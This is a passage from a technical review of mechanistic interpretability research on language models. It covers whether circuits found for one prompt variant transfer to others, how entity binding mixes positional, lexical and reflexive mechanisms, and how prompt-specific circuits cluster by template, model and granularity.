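where f is faithfulness. Both terms use the same test prompts, so a variant that is simply hard for circuits in general does not produce a shortfall. A transfer fails if the shortfall exceeds the larger of the two variants' noise floors, their term for the resampling noise in the previous section. These floors ranged from 1.3 percentage points on arithmetic to 21.9 on entity binding. One further pair had a floor of about 122 points, because the full model barely outscored the empty circuit on one of its variants, and Rai and colleagues excluded it. That left 136 pairs:

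| Task | Pairs | Transfer both ways | Transfer one way | Transfer neither way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 21 | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 101 | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Arithmetic | 5 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Sequence completion | 9 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 136 | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Fewer than a third of the pairs transferred in both directions, but 172 of the 272 individual transfers (63%) succeeded. Entity binding supplied three quarters of the pairs, so the totals mostly reflect that task. Sequence completion always transferred, so changing the prompts does not always make transfer fail.

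The failures also vary greatly in size. The two on arithmetic were shortfalls of about 3 points, which count as failures only because the noise there was so small. In Llama, by contrast, the circuit found on two-person IOI scored 0.57 on three-person prompts, while the circuit found on three-person prompts scored 0.98 on them.

The largest gap that Rai and colleagues highlight comes from entity binding in Qwen. Each prompt listed eight items in eight boxes, and the variants differed in which box the question asked about. On questions about the eighth box, the circuit found on those questions scored 0.93 and the circuit found on first-box questions scored 0.27. (The main text gives 0.93 as the first-box circuit's score on first-box questions, but the detailed results give 0.80.) The eighth-box circuit showed no shortfall on first-box questions, where it scored 1.22.

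The score of 1.22 shows a weakness in the criterion, which penalises only scores that are too low. In Qwen, a circuit found on lists of eight items scored 1.98 on lists of two, so it produced nearly twice the model's own effect, yet this counts as a successful transfer. If the aim is to match the model, the transfer failed, and the reported number of pairs that transfer both ways is too high.

### Name order again

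The variants include ABBA and BABA, so the experiment supplies a test that was missing from the work of Chen and colleagues, who found circuits for each name order without reporting how they did on the other. These are the results for GPT-2 small under EAP-IG and under direct ablation of each edge:

| Circuit found on | EAP-IG, tested on ABBA | EAP-IG, tested on BABA | Direct ablation, tested on ABBA | Direct ablation, tested on BABA |
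|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABBA | 0.59 | 0.52 | 0.87 | 0.54 |
| BABA | 0.55 | 0.85 | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| Both orders pooled | 0.40 | 0.76 | 0.57 | 0.95 |

The ABBA circuits keep over half of the model's effect on BABA prompts. A circuit that repeated the first name would favour the wrong answer on those prompts, so these circuits are not simple position shortcuts. The circuits of Chen and colleagues could still be shortcuts, because they came from learned masks, with everything outside the circuit set to zero and three useful edges forbidden.

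The pooled circuits did worse on ABBA than either circuit found on a single name order. Their pooled scores of 0.73 and 0.94 were close to their BABA scores, which obscured the poor performance on ABBA. Miller and colleagues had found a gap in the same direction for the original 26-head circuit. Pooling did not weight the two orders equally, even though the prompts looked balanced.

### What a failed transfer means

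Rai and colleagues give two possible explanations for one-way transfer. The mechanism for one variant may include everything needed for the other, or the two variants may use distinct mechanisms that partly overlap. Three-person IOI in Llama fits the first explanation. The three-person circuit scored 0.98 on two-person prompts, higher than the 0.90 scored by the circuit found on those prompts, and a procedure that can eliminate two names can presumably eliminate one.

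Comparing the circuits' edges cannot directly show whether one variant's mechanism includes the other's. All the circuits had the same number of edges, so none could contain a different one. A researcher would have to compare a small circuit for the simpler variant with a larger one for the harder variant.

A third possibility is that the search found a poor circuit for one variant. In Qwen, the circuit found on lists of three items scored only 0.41 on new lists of three, while the circuits found on the other lengths from two to eight scored between 0.82 and 1.55 on the same prompts. The three-item circuit also scored only 0.44 on lists of eight, where the circuit found on those lists scored 1.06. A poor three-item circuit is the most likely cause of this apparent one-way transfer.

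The noise floor does not account for variation between circuit searches, because it keeps the circuit fixed and resamples only the test prompts. A second circuit found on new prompts of the same variant might also perform worse than the first. For this reason, *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* repeats the search for each condition when it tests transfer between prompts with common and rare words.

Failure in both directions is harder to blame on one bad circuit, since each circuit beats the other on its own variant. Rai and colleagues treat the seven pairs of this kind as their strongest evidence for different mechanisms:

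| Model | Variants | Shortfalls (points) | Noise floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Third and eighth box | 53.8 and 12.1 | 5.8 |
| Qwen | Fourth and eighth box | 30.1 and 5.9 | 5.3 |
| Llama | First and eighth box | 39.0 and 18.1 | 12.2 |
| GPT-2 small | Names and letters | 27.0 and 12.7 | 4.0 |
| Llama | Names and letters | 14.2 and 10.1 | 3.2 |
| Qwen | Names and letters | 7.8 and 26.9 | 5.8 |
| Llama | Three people and added sentence | 6.4 and 24.2 | 4.7 |

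Three of the pairs barely exceeded the floor in one direction, and modest noise from the search could turn them into one-way transfers. Transfer between names and letters failed most consistently, in both directions in all three models. But the letter prompts differ in more than vocabulary. They end with "Person", which has already occurred three times, each time followed by a letter. Induction heads, which copy whatever followed an earlier occurrence of the current word, could therefore contribute to the answer in a way they could not on ordinary IOI prompts.

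Edge overlap poorly predicts which pairs transfer. The median overlap was 0.45 for pairs that failed both ways, 0.55 for one-way pairs and 0.54 for pairs that transferred both ways. Two circuits found on separate halves of the same variant overlapped by only 0.58, so most of the apparent structural difference between variants also appears within a single variant. The circuits for adding two numbers and adding three overlapped by just 0.36, although they worked equally well on both kinds of sum. *Same Task, Different Circuits* also compared the structure and function of circuits separately, for text and images.

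Rai and colleagues then grouped prompts by their attribution scores instead of by labels chosen in advance. Both approaches assume that prompts fall into groups, but the evidence on entity binding suggests that the divisions are less clear-cut.

### Three mechanisms at once in entity binding

A model that answers questions about the first and eighth boxes with different circuits might switch from one mechanism to another. It might also run several mechanisms on every prompt and rely on them to different degrees. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, tested this with lists of up to 20 pairs, such as "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam", followed by a question about one of them. They distinguish three ways to retrieve the answer:

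- The positional mechanism finds where in the list the queried pair is, and retrieves the answer from that place.
- The lexical mechanism uses the queried word itself. Asked what Ann loves, it looks for the item bound to "Ann".
- The reflexive mechanism uses a pointer to the answer word, which an earlier step has already worked out from the question.

The last one works in a seemingly roundabout way because tokens in a transformer cannot attend to later tokens. In "Tim loves tea", the model reads "Tim" before "tea", so it cannot store "tea" at the position of "Tim". If the question is "Who loves tea?", a lexical search for a name tagged with "tea" would find nothing.

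All three mechanisms give the same answer on an ordinary prompt. To tell them apart, Gur-Arieh and colleagues took the model's internal state at the last token of one prompt, just before the model retrieves the answer, and inserted it into a run on a second prompt. In their example, the second prompt lists four facts in this order: Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea. The question is what Tim loves.

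The inserted state comes from a prompt in which Ann is second in the list and loves pie, and the question is about Ann. If the model answers "jam", it has used the position, since jam is second in the receiving prompt's list. If it answers "ale", it has used the name "Ann". If it answers "pie", it has followed the pointer. If it answers "tea", the insertion had no effect.

With 20 pairs or triples in the list, Gemma-2-2B relied almost entirely on position for the first and last entries. In the middle, position accounted for only about 20% of its answers. Many other answers were near the indicated position but not exactly at it, so the positional signal seemed imprecise there. The lexical and reflexive signals were more precise and compensated for this. The reflexive signal dominated when the answer came first in its group, and the lexical signal dominated when it came last.

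In the test for the reflexive mechanism, the model would also output "pie" if the inserted state already contained the answer instead of a pointer to it. To separate these explanations, Gur-Arieh and colleagues changed the first prompt so that its answer was "cod", a word missing from the second. The model should then output "cod" if the state contained the answer, but not if it contained a pointer, which would have nothing to point to. The model did not output "cod". It did when they repeated the insertion one layer later, after retrieval, so the first result was not just due to the model being unable to output foods that the prompt had not mentioned.

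They then asked how well a simple sum of the three signals predicts the model's choices. For the entry at place i in the list, the predicted logit is

Y(i) = w_pos · N(i; p, σ(p)²) + w_lex(l) · [i = l] + w_ref(r) · [i = r]

where p, l and r are the places that the positional, lexical and reflexive signals indicate. N is a bell curve centred on p, whose width σ depends on p, and each square bracket is 1 if the equation inside it holds and 0 otherwise. They fitted the weights to averaged results for all 8,000 combinations of p, l and r, holding back part of the data for testing. On a similarity scale where 1 means identical predictions, the full formula averaged 0.95. Exact position alone scored 0.44, less than the 0.50 for treating all entries as equally likely.

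Leaving out one term at a time shows how the balance changes with the question:

| Terms in the formula | Answer first in its group | Answer last in its group |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| Without positional | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Without lexical | 0.94 | 0.75 |
| Without reflexive | 0.69 | 0.92 |

The lexical signal had a stronger effect when the place it indicated was near the positional signal's, and a weaker effect when it was near the reflexive signal's. This interaction is hard to explain unless the mechanisms operate together on the same prompt. An average over many prompts would not be enough to show this, because it could look like a mixture even if the model used only one mechanism on each prompt.

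This kind of mixture can make components look necessary for the pooled prompts even if the model uses the same mechanism for all of them. For example, an edge that carries the lexical signal might be necessary for questions about the middle entries but not for questions about the first, where position is enough.

The mixture only partly explains the results for the eight boxes. Rai and colleagues asked which item was in a given box. The item comes first in its group, so position and the reflexive pointer should matter most. If the first and last boxes both depend on position, their circuits should resemble each other more than those for the middle boxes. But in Qwen the first-box and eighth-box circuits had the lowest overlap, 0.41, compared with 0.60–0.76 for neighbouring boxes. The transfer scores do set the last box apart, since the first-box circuit scored at least 0.68 on questions about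 each of the first seven boxes but 0.27 on the eighth. Perhaps the model represents "first" and "last" through different components, but neither experiment tested that.

The balance also depends on the model. Enouen and Galhotra (2026), in *Shifting Mechanisms*, applied the same kind of insertion to 22 models and 29 binding tasks. Position accounted for 65% of the answers they could assign to one of the three mechanisms in Qwen2.5-72B, but only 22% in the smallest Gemma-4 model. The leading mechanism differed with positional encoding, the way a transformer represents word order. Position had the largest share in all 13 models that use the same kind of encoding in every layer, while the lexical or reflexive mechanism had the largest share in all nine that vary it between layers.

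These models differ in many other ways, so Enouen and Galhotra also compared three small models with the same training settings. The ratio of positional to other answers was 0.30 when every layer had positional encoding and could attend to the whole text. It rose to 0.40 when half of the layers could attend only to nearby words, and fell to 0.14 when the remaining layers also lost their positional encoding. The shift away from positional answers therefore seems to come from removing the encoding.

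Their results also show that pooling can hide differences between tasks. The claim that position comes first in conventional models holds for the 29 tasks pooled together. But in the small conventional model, which they tested only on a task about boxes, 57% of answers were lexical and 18% positional. They attribute this to the task, which favours lexical retrieval.

### Arithmetic with longer numbers

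Sun, Sun and Shepard (2024), in *Algorithmic Phase Transitions in Language Models*, reported that Gemma-2-2B changes its method of addition depending on how many digits the numbers have, whereas a person adds four-digit and eight-digit numbers the same way. They divided addition into 64 sub-tasks, one for every combination of one to eight digits in each number, and measured how much each attention head contributed to each sub-task. The patterns fell into three groups: numbers of equal length, sums with a one-digit number, and everything else. They described the changes between these groups as sharp transitions between algorithms.

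The evidence was weaker than that description suggests. They had chosen the three groups after seeing where accuracy changed, and they patched only attention heads because they thought MLP blocks mainly store facts. They also acknowledged that they had not yet worked out what algorithm the model used in any group. The model could use a single algorithm for all three groups even if the most important heads differ between them.

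Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, returned to the same 64 sub-tasks with a more careful measure. Instead of choosing which edges belong to a circuit, this approach gives every edge e a score,

c(e) = average of [ L(model without e) − L(model) ]

where L is a measure of performance. Sun calls the full list of scores a soft circuit. Two soft circuits are similar if they rank the edges in a similar order, as measured by Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. A model's circuit stability on a task is the average correlation between the soft circuits of randomly chosen sub-tasks. If there are several ways to divide the task, the lowest average counts.

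When Sun linked sub-tasks whose correlation was at least 0.6, they formed about five families. These were sums with numbers of equal length, lengths that differed by one digit, a longer first number, a longer second number, and a single-digit second number. The number of families depends largely on the threshold. At 0.4 there was only one, and near 1 every sub-task was separate. Most families appeared at thresholds between 0.58 and 0.79, which suggests gradual variation around a common set of edges rather than five separate algorithms.

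Rank correlation may also exaggerate the differences. It includes all of the model's roughly 79,000 edges, most of which usually have very little effect on any one task. If noise determines the order of these minor edges, two soft circuits can correlate poorly even when they agree on the edges that matter.

The families corresponded to differences in accuracy. Gemma-2-2B was right on 70% of sums of a six-digit and a two-digit number, but on only 47% when the two-digit number came first. Accuracy was 67% for two six-digit numbers and 22% when the second had seven digits. Sun concludes that the model does not fully use the rules of addition, such as the fact that order doesn't matter. This follows from the accuracies alone. The soft circuits also show that the model's internal processing varies with the type of sum in a similar way, but they don't show that this causes the errors.

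Stability is not always desirable, either. Sun also tested phi-1.5, a small Microsoft model, on logical expressions. Adding brackets to an expression that contains only "not" leaves its value unchanged, yet the model used measurably different soft circuits with and without brackets, and its accuracy fell by 40% when brackets were added. In expressions that also contain "and", brackets can change the value, so different processing is appropriate. The soft circuits again differed, but accuracy changed much less. Sun accepts that different soft circuits may carry out the same algorithm, but still prefers a model without such duplicates, arguing that simpler models tend to generalise better.

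### Arithmetic in digits and in words

Transfer between ways of writing a sum is easier to interpret, because the calculation stays the same. Rai and colleagues found that Llama's circuits for "10 + 50 =" and for questions such as "What is the addition of 20 and 40?" were almost interchangeable. But those questions still contained digits. In *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning*, de Varda, Pandey and colleagues (2026) spelled the numbers out in English, Spanish and Italian, and found much larger differences.

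They tested 13 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters on 2,000 addition and subtraction problems. For each problem, they swapped the plus and minus signs to make a corrupted version, then estimated which units in the MLP blocks made the model prefer its answer to the original problem. They used the model's own answers, right or wrong, because a model that is mostly wrong may not be using the circuit that a search based on correct answers would look for. The top 1% of units on problems written in digits formed the numeric circuit.

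| Format | Median accuracy | Average overlap with the numeric circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Digits | 87.4% | – |
| English words | 36.4% | 0.145 |
| Spanish words | 17.9% | 0.078 |
| Italian words | 6.8% | 0.069 |

The overlaps are low, but two random sets of this size would overlap by only about 0.005. Models with more overlap tended to be more accurate in English (a correlation of 0.75) and Spanish (0.58). The trend in Italian was not statistically significant, and with 13 models even the significant correlations are imprecise.

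The results for individual problems are more informative. De Varda and colleagues added up the attribution scores of the units in the numeric circuit for each problem. In English, higher totals were correlated with correct answers in 12 of the 13 models, with a median correlation of 0.38. The models almost always failed when the total was low, but they also often failed when it was high. Using the numeric circuit therefore looks close to necessary for solving these problems, but it is not sufficient.

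Here "necessary" describes a pattern across problems, which is a weaker claim than saying the circuit is indispensable. To test for a causal role, de Varda and colleagues inserted the numeric circuit's activity on the original problem into a run on the version with swapped signs. The more this restored the model's original preference on a problem, the more likely the model was to get that problem right. The relationship was positive in 35 of 38 combinations of model and format, and stronger than for random units. But they did not search for a circuit that solves spelled-out problems without these units, or test whether the numeric circuit can solve such problems by itself.

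De Varda and colleagues balanced the samples for Llama-3.1-8B so that 80% of the answers in each format were correct. The circuit found on any one format, not just digits, then predicted success in all the others, with correlations of 0.26–0.53. A numeric circuit found only on problems that the model got wrong did not predict success on problems written in words. These results suggest that the formats share some arithmetic machinery, and that the model often fails to use it when the numbers are in words.

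In English, a simple measure of the model's uncertainty about its next token explained slightly more of the variation in correctness than the circuit did (11.9% against 11.0%), and in Spanish it explained far more (20.4% against 5.3%). The circuit still added information that the uncertainty measure did not provide.

Overlap between digits and words can be low even if the model adds both in the same way. The model has to convert "forty-four" into some internal form of 44 before it can add, and if that conversion fails, the shared addition components have no usable input. De Varda and colleagues measured units only at the last token of the prompt, by which point much of the conversion may already have happened or failed, so their results cannot distinguish a different method of calculation from a failure to read the numbers.

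## Tracing single prompts and grouping them by their circuits

Transfer experiments compare variants that researchers chose in advance, so they can miss a division that nobody thought to test. The alternative is to find a separate circuit for every prompt and see which circuits resemble each other. This usually takes four steps:

1. Find a circuit for each prompt by itself, without averaging over prompts.
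2. Measure the distance between every pair of circuits. The usual measure is the Jaccard distance, which is 1 minus the overlap.
3. Run a clustering algorithm, which puts circuits that are close together in the same group.
4. Compare the groups with the templates, name orders or other labels, which the algorithm did not use.

If the groups match the labels, the circuits the search found differ in some way between labels. The templates could use different mechanisms, or one template could just need an extra edge because it has an extra word.

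### How ACC++ finds what makes a head attend

*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) traces single prompts with a method named ACC++. ACC stands for attention-causal communication, the idea that earlier components make a head attend to a token by writing particular information into the residual stream. The method needs only one run of the model on each prompt and no corrupted prompts. A trace in GPT-2 small takes 5–10 seconds.

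Suppose that a head at token d attends to an earlier token s. The strength of its attention depends on a score computed from x(d) and x(s), the residual streams at the two tokens, and a matrix that combines the head's query and key weights. A standard technique, singular value decomposition, splits this matrix into separate channels:

score(d, s) = Σ σ(k) · [x(d) · u(k)] · [v(k) · x(s)]

Each channel k has a query direction u(k), a key direction v(k) and a strength σ(k). The channel raises the score when the stream at d points along u(k) and the stream at s points along v(k).

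Each stream is also a sum of earlier components' outputs, so the score splits further into each component's contribution through each channel. Franco and colleagues treat every component-channel pair as a candidate signal. Head 9.9 of GPT-2 small has 64 channels and 118 earlier components, counting the input embedding, which makes about 7,500 candidates on the query side and as many on the key side.

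ACC++ narrows these down for each side in turn:

1. It estimates how much each candidate adds to the head's attention to s, using averaged gradients much as EAP-IG does for edges. A head's attention over all the available tokens sums to 1, so a candidate can also help by lowering the score of a competing token.
2. It removes the candidates one at a time, starting with the highest estimate, and recalculates the attention after each removal.
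3. It stops when the attention falls below a threshold. The removed candidates are the signals that caused the head to attend to s.

For IOI, the threshold is 2.5 divided by the number of tokens the head could attend to, or about 0.17 at the fifteenth token. ACC++ starts with the components that directly affect the logit of the right answer and works backwards, repeating the procedure for every head it reaches. On IOI in GPT-2 small, its circuits averaged 154 edges, compared with 639 for an earlier version of the method. Most signals used a single channel.

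These circuits explain less than the ones in earlier experiments. Their edges show why a head attends to a token, but not what the head copies from it, and ACC++ does not trace what caused an MLP block to write a signal. Franco and colleagues also test a different kind of sufficiency. They check that removing the signals reduces the head's attention, not that the circuit can produce the answer with everything else ablated. Removing the signals changed IOI performance more than removing random ones, but the circuits have no faithfulness scores, and the method cannot show that a component is indispensable.

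### Different clusters in different models

Franco and colleagues wrote 3,000 IOI prompts, 100 for each combination of fifteen wordings and two name orders. They traced the prompts that each of three models answered correctly, and described each circuit by its edges and the channels those edges used. They then clustered the circuits by repeatedly merging the two groups with the smallest average distance between their circuits.

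| Model | Main division between circuits |
|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | Two clear clusters, one for ABBA and one for BABA, with no clear subgroups by wording |
| Pythia-160M | Many small clusters that follow the wording, with little sign of name order |
| Gemma-2-2B | Some tendency to separate by name order, but several clusters mix both orders and wordings |

The right way to split a task therefore depends on the model. Separating the same IOI prompts by name order matches the main division in GPT-2 small but would miss the one in Pythia-160M.

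The clusters also depend on how detailed the circuit description is. They were clearest with edges and channels, less clear with edges alone, and least clear with only a list of heads and MLP blocks. Recording only the components in each circuit would make the templates look more similar.

A small difference can be enough to create a separate cluster. Franco and colleagues compared Pythia-160M's circuits for a prompt about two people "working at" a store and one about two people "commuting to" a station. The heads in the two circuits received nearly the same signals. One difference was that, in the second prompt, head 4.5 was also active at the "to" just before the answer. Franco and colleagues suggest that the model has to distinguish this "to" from the one after "commuting". The difference would then be an adjustment to the wording rather than another way of identifying the receiver.

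### One head with different signals

To compare the two clusters in GPT-2 small, Franco and colleagues chose a representative circuit from each, the one with the smallest average distance to the rest of its cluster. For every head, they added up the incoming signals in each circuit and measured the cosine similarity between the two totals, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

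Many heads, including head 5.9, received similar signals in both circuits. In other cases, different heads seemed to serve the same function in the two circuits. For example, the query-side signals into head 3.2 in the BABA circuit closely matched those into head 4.7 in the ABBA circuit.

Head 9.9, one of the three main name movers, appeared in both circuits but received quite different signals in each. The similarity between those signals was negative on the query side and close to zero on the key side. Comparing only which heads appear in each circuit would not have revealed this difference.

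To label the signals automatically, Franco and colleagues searched 10,000 text passages for the token pairs on which each signal was strongest, then had a language model describe what the top 40 examples had in common. One signal that head 8.6 sends to 9.9 was strongest in code and mathematics, often on the second of two matching items, such as "a2" after "a1" or "Y" after "X".

The representative BABA prompt is "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to". Four heads mark "Kelly" with a signal labelled "second item in a parallel pair". Head 8.6, one of the S-inhibition heads, writes a matching signal at the final "to". Head 9.9 therefore attends to "Kelly" and copies the name to the output.

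In the ABBA prompt, "While Justin and Daniel were working at the house, Daniel gave a snack to", the receiver's name comes first, so the "second item" signal would point to the wrong person. Head 9.9 instead receives signals with vaguer labels, such as "structural or sequence-completing token". Both circuits also use a "proper noun" signal, which the same five MLP blocks write at the receiver's name.

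Franco and colleagues conclude that the two name orders feed the same head through different upstream mechanisms. However, a single mechanism could also produce opposite signals, because the S-inhibition heads steer the name movers' attention away from the first name's position in BABA and the second name's position in ABBA. This could explain the negative similarity, but it less easily explains why the circuits use different edges and channels, or why the ABBA circuit has no obvious "first item" signal. The circuits that Rai and colleagues found on one name order kept over half of the model's effect on the other, which also suggests that the two orders share much of their mechanism.

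The labels are uncertain. In a larger test, a second language model judged whether each label fitted a signal's strongest passages better than random ones. The labels passed for 63% of the signals in GPT-2 small, 50% in Pythia-160M and 31% in Gemma-2-2B. Franco and colleagues used a different model to label the two representative circuits and report no such scores for those labels. They describe the interpretations as suggestive. One could test the "second item" label directly by removing that signal and checking whether accuracy falls on BABA prompts but not on ABBA prompts.

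They also ran the experiment in English, Spanish, French and Portuguese on mGPT, a multilingual model. The circuits clustered first by name order and then by language, although they used mostly the same components in every language. More closely related languages had more similar circuits, and circuit distance had a correlation of 0.88 with the languages' genetic distance. This is weak evidence because four languages make only six pairs. In Gemma-2-2B, the circuits clustered by language but not by name order.

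### Two groups of agreement prompts

Wu and colleagues clustered single-prompt circuits too, but found them by patching from corrupted prompts. Their method, CEAP, changes one step of EAP-IG, which multiplies the total change in an edge's signal by an average gradient. CEAP instead takes the gradient at each step from the corrupted input to the clean one, multiplies it by the change in the signal during that step, and adds up the results:

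score(e) = Σ gradient(step) · change in e during that step

The difference matters when a signal changes most at a point where it has little effect on the output. Wu and colleagues construct an example in which one edge contributes 2/3 to the output and another contributes 1. EAP-IG's averaging scores them 10/9 and 1, which reverses their order, while CEAP recovers the true contributions.

They took 1,000 prompts for each of three tasks: subject-verb agreement, IOI, and greater-than, in which the model must predict a later year. They found a circuit for every prompt in GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M, generally using the smallest circuit size that brought average unfaithfulness below 0.2. The IOI circuits in GPT-2 small missed that target even with 6,000 edges, about a fifth of the model, so they are less reliable.

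The clearest division was among agreement prompts in GPT-2 small, where the templates fell into two groups. Circuits overlapped substantially within each group and almost not at all between them. Wu and colleagues conclude that different templates activate different circuits. Because people can phrase a task in countless ways, they argue that it may be impossible to find a comprehensive circuit for a task, and that editing a known circuit to change a model's behaviour may fail on new templates.

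The result does not fully support the conclusion about comprehensive circuits. The agreement task's 30 templates, counting singular and plural versions separately, formed only two clear groups. Most new templates might fall into an existing group, and a small number of circuits would then cover the task.

The templates also differ in which noun changes between the clean and corrupted prompts, and this could produce two groups by itself. The changed noun is the last word in 12 templates, as in "The teachers the parent" and "The teachers the parents", and comes earlier in the other 18. Patching finds the edges that carry the changed information. When the changed noun comes last, that information is already at the position where the model predicts the verb; otherwise, attention heads have to move it there. The two groups' circuits could therefore share few edges even if the model used the same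 agreement rule for both. Wu and colleagues do not test this explanation.

Transfer tests between the two groups would help, but Wu and colleagues report only one exchange, between two single prompts whose circuits overlapped by 0.126. The scores below are the probability of the right verb forms minus the probability of the wrong ones:

| Prompt | Full model | Its own circuit | The other prompt's circuit |
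|---|---|---|---|
| "The senators like to watch television shows and" | 0.353 | 0.336 | 0.257 |
| "The teachers the parent" | 0.120 | 0.072 | −0.224 |

The circuit from the second prompt worked fairly well on the first, despite the low overlap. When the circuit from the first prompt was tested on the second, the model favoured the wrong verb forms, and Wu and colleagues say that the circuit pushed the model the opposite way. The table does not rule out that the circuit had no effect, because the scores do not use the corrupted prompt as a baseline. A circuit that carried none of the relevant information would leave the model responding as it does to the corrupted prompt, "The teachers the parents", which calls for a plural verb, so its score would probably be negative too.

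Groups are not always this distinct. In the greater-than task, Wu and colleagues separated prompts by the tens digit of the starting year, so 1345 and 1352 counted as different templates. The circuits for digits 1 to 9 formed a continuum. A clustering algorithm told to find several groups would still divide them, but the boundaries would be arbitrary.

### Sparse models do not clearly merge the circuits

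Wu and colleagues see separate circuits for different templates as a sign of redundancy, since a person can handle all the templates with one rule. They asked whether a model with fewer connections would have to reuse one circuit. They tested models that other researchers had trained on Python code with most weights held at zero. Earlier work had found that this design shrinks the circuits for individual tasks.

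The models performed two tasks. In one, they had to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In the other, they had to continue correctly after "else" or "elif". Wu and colleagues found a circuit for each prompt, with about 5.2% of the edges, and measured the average overlap between circuits from different templates:

| Model | Quotation marks | "else" and "elif" |
|---|---|---|
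| Dense | 0.37 | 0.39 |
| 14.8 million nonzero weights | 0.31 | 0.36 |
| 3.7 million nonzero weights | 0.31 | 0.39 |
| 0.9 million nonzero weights | 0.34 | 0.45 |

The dense model and the model with 3.7 million nonzero weights are the fairest pair to compare, because they predict text about equally well. The sparse model had less overlap between templates on quotation marks and about the same on "else" and "elif", so sparsity did not increase the overlap.

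Among the sparse models, overlap between templates did rise as the number of nonzero weights fell, but overlap between the circuits for the two different tasks rose too. With so few connections, a model may have to use the same ones for many purposes, whether or not it uses the same method for each template. Wu and colleagues leave open whether the rise in overlap between templates reflects a shared method or only the shortage of connections. Models that also had sparse activations showed still less overlap between templates on both tasks than the comparable model with sparse weights alone.

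### Grouping prompts before finding circuits

Rai and colleagues use single-prompt scores only to form the groups, then find one circuit for each group in the usual way. They call the general approach data-driven circuit discovery, and the version that uses clustering DCD-Cluster. It works as follows:

1. Score every edge on every prompt with an attribution method such as EAP-IG.
2. For each prompt, keep the smallest set of edges that accounts for 99% of the total absolute score. Mark these edges 1 and all the others 0.
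3. Compress each list of ones and zeros into 20 numbers with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the prompts differ most.
4. Divide the prompts into K groups with k-means, an algorithm that assigns each prompt to the nearest group centre and moves the centres until the groups settle.
5. Find a circuit for each group and score it on new prompts of every kind.

The third step is necessary because the original lists range from about 10,000 entries for GPT-2 small to about a million for Llama-3.1-8B. The researcher can choose K using a statistical criterion or, if it is known, the number of variants.

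Rai and colleagues first tried this on mixtures of 1,000 prompts from different tasks. In GPT-2 small, they combined three variants of IOI with three of sequence completion. The algorithm returned seven groups, four containing only IOI prompts and three containing only sequences. The circuits for the sequence groups worked well on sequences and scored near zero on almost all IOI prompts, and the IOI circuits did the reverse. When Rai and colleagues divided the same prompts at random, every group contained both tasks and every circuit worked on both.

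The groups within IOI matched the variants less well. One group contained mainly three-person prompts, another mainly two-person prompts, and two others mainly prompts that used letters as names. But only one of the two letter groups produced a circuit that worked best on letter prompts. Prompts with similar attribution patterns therefore don't always yield a circuit specific to them.

They then applied the method to the 136 pairs of variants from their transfer experiments, starting with the seven pairs that had failed to transfer in both directions. The method put all of the IOI prompts in these pairs, and 87–99% of the entity-binding prompts, into groups dominated by one variant, compared with 50% under random assignment. The exceptions were questions about the third and fourth boxes in Qwen, which were spread over several groups.

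The circuits separated less clearly than the prompts did. In four of the seven pairs, different circuits covered different variants, and a fifth pair showed this more weakly. Random groups produced a boundary in two of the seven, which is a small difference from four with so few pairs. For the other 129 pairs, the clusters were not consistently better organised than random groups.

Rai and colleagues also gave the method the number of variants in these tests, setting K to that number because the statistical criterion produced too many groups. They did not give it the labels showing which prompt belonged to which variant.

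For these reasons, Rai and colleagues call the clusters hypotheses about different mechanisms. The method assumes that attribution scores reflect how the model processes a prompt, and the resulting groups depend on K, the compression and the clustering algorithm. A researcher still has to work out what the prompts in a group have in common and whether the circuits behave differently. Rai and colleagues also leave open how to assign new prompts to existing groups.

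### Whole components and single neurons

How similar two prompts look also depends on the size of the parts in their circuits. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, compared circuits made of attention heads and whole MLP blocks with circuits made of individual MLP neurons. They tested six tasks, including IOI, addition and multiple-choice science questions, on five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters.

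For each of 1,000 prompts per task, they took the highest-scoring 10% of components or neurons as that prompt's circuit. The consensus circuit for the task consisted of everything that appeared in at least half of these. They then measured reuse, which is the average share of a single prompt's circuit that belongs to the consensus:

reuse = (1/n) · Σ |consensus ∩ circuit(i)| / |circuit(i)|

They also measured how specific each consensus circuit was to its task. They removed a task's own circuit, recorded the drop in accuracy, and subtracted the average drop on that task when they removed each of the other five tasks' circuits instead. If this difference, the specificity gap, is near zero, removing the other circuits lowered accuracy about as much on average. They found the circuits with EAP-IG and with relevance patching (RelP), which replaces the gradient with another measure of how much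 each part contributed to the output.

| | Median reuse, EAP-IG | Median reuse, RelP | Specificity gap, EAP-IG | Specificity gap, RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks | 88.6% | 78.4% | 0.7 points | 5.4 points |
| MLP neurons | 3.9% | 4.5% | 29.4 points | 26.8 points |

By the first measure, a model appears to use nearly the same circuit for every prompt in a task when circuits are made of whole components, but a different circuit for every prompt when they are made of neurons, even though the prompts and models are the same.

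The high figure for whole components is partly a result of the method. Gemma-2-2B has 208 attention heads and 26 MLP blocks, so a 10% circuit contains 23 components. In the two Gemma models, 93.5% and 98.5% of the components in the EAP-IG circuits were MLP blocks. Two circuits that each include 22 of the 26 MLP blocks must share at least 18 of them, whatever the prompts are. The specificity gap was also small, as removing another task's circuit did nearly as much damage as removing the task's own. The model can evidently use the same components on different prompts without processing them in the same way.

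The low figure for neurons is still higher than chance. If every circuit were a random 10% of the neurons, almost no neuron would appear in half of 1,000 circuits, and reuse would be about zero. The few neurons that do recur also matter, because removing them damaged their own task much more than removing the recurring neurons of other tasks did. The exception was IOI, where removing them left accuracy unchanged, possibly because IOI depends more on attention heads, which the neuron circuits leave out.

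The choice of attribution method made a surprisingly large difference. For whole components, the EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the same task overlapped by only 0.23 on average, while the EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks overlapped by 0.56 on average. Comparing circuits for different templates is therefore unsafe if they come from different methods.

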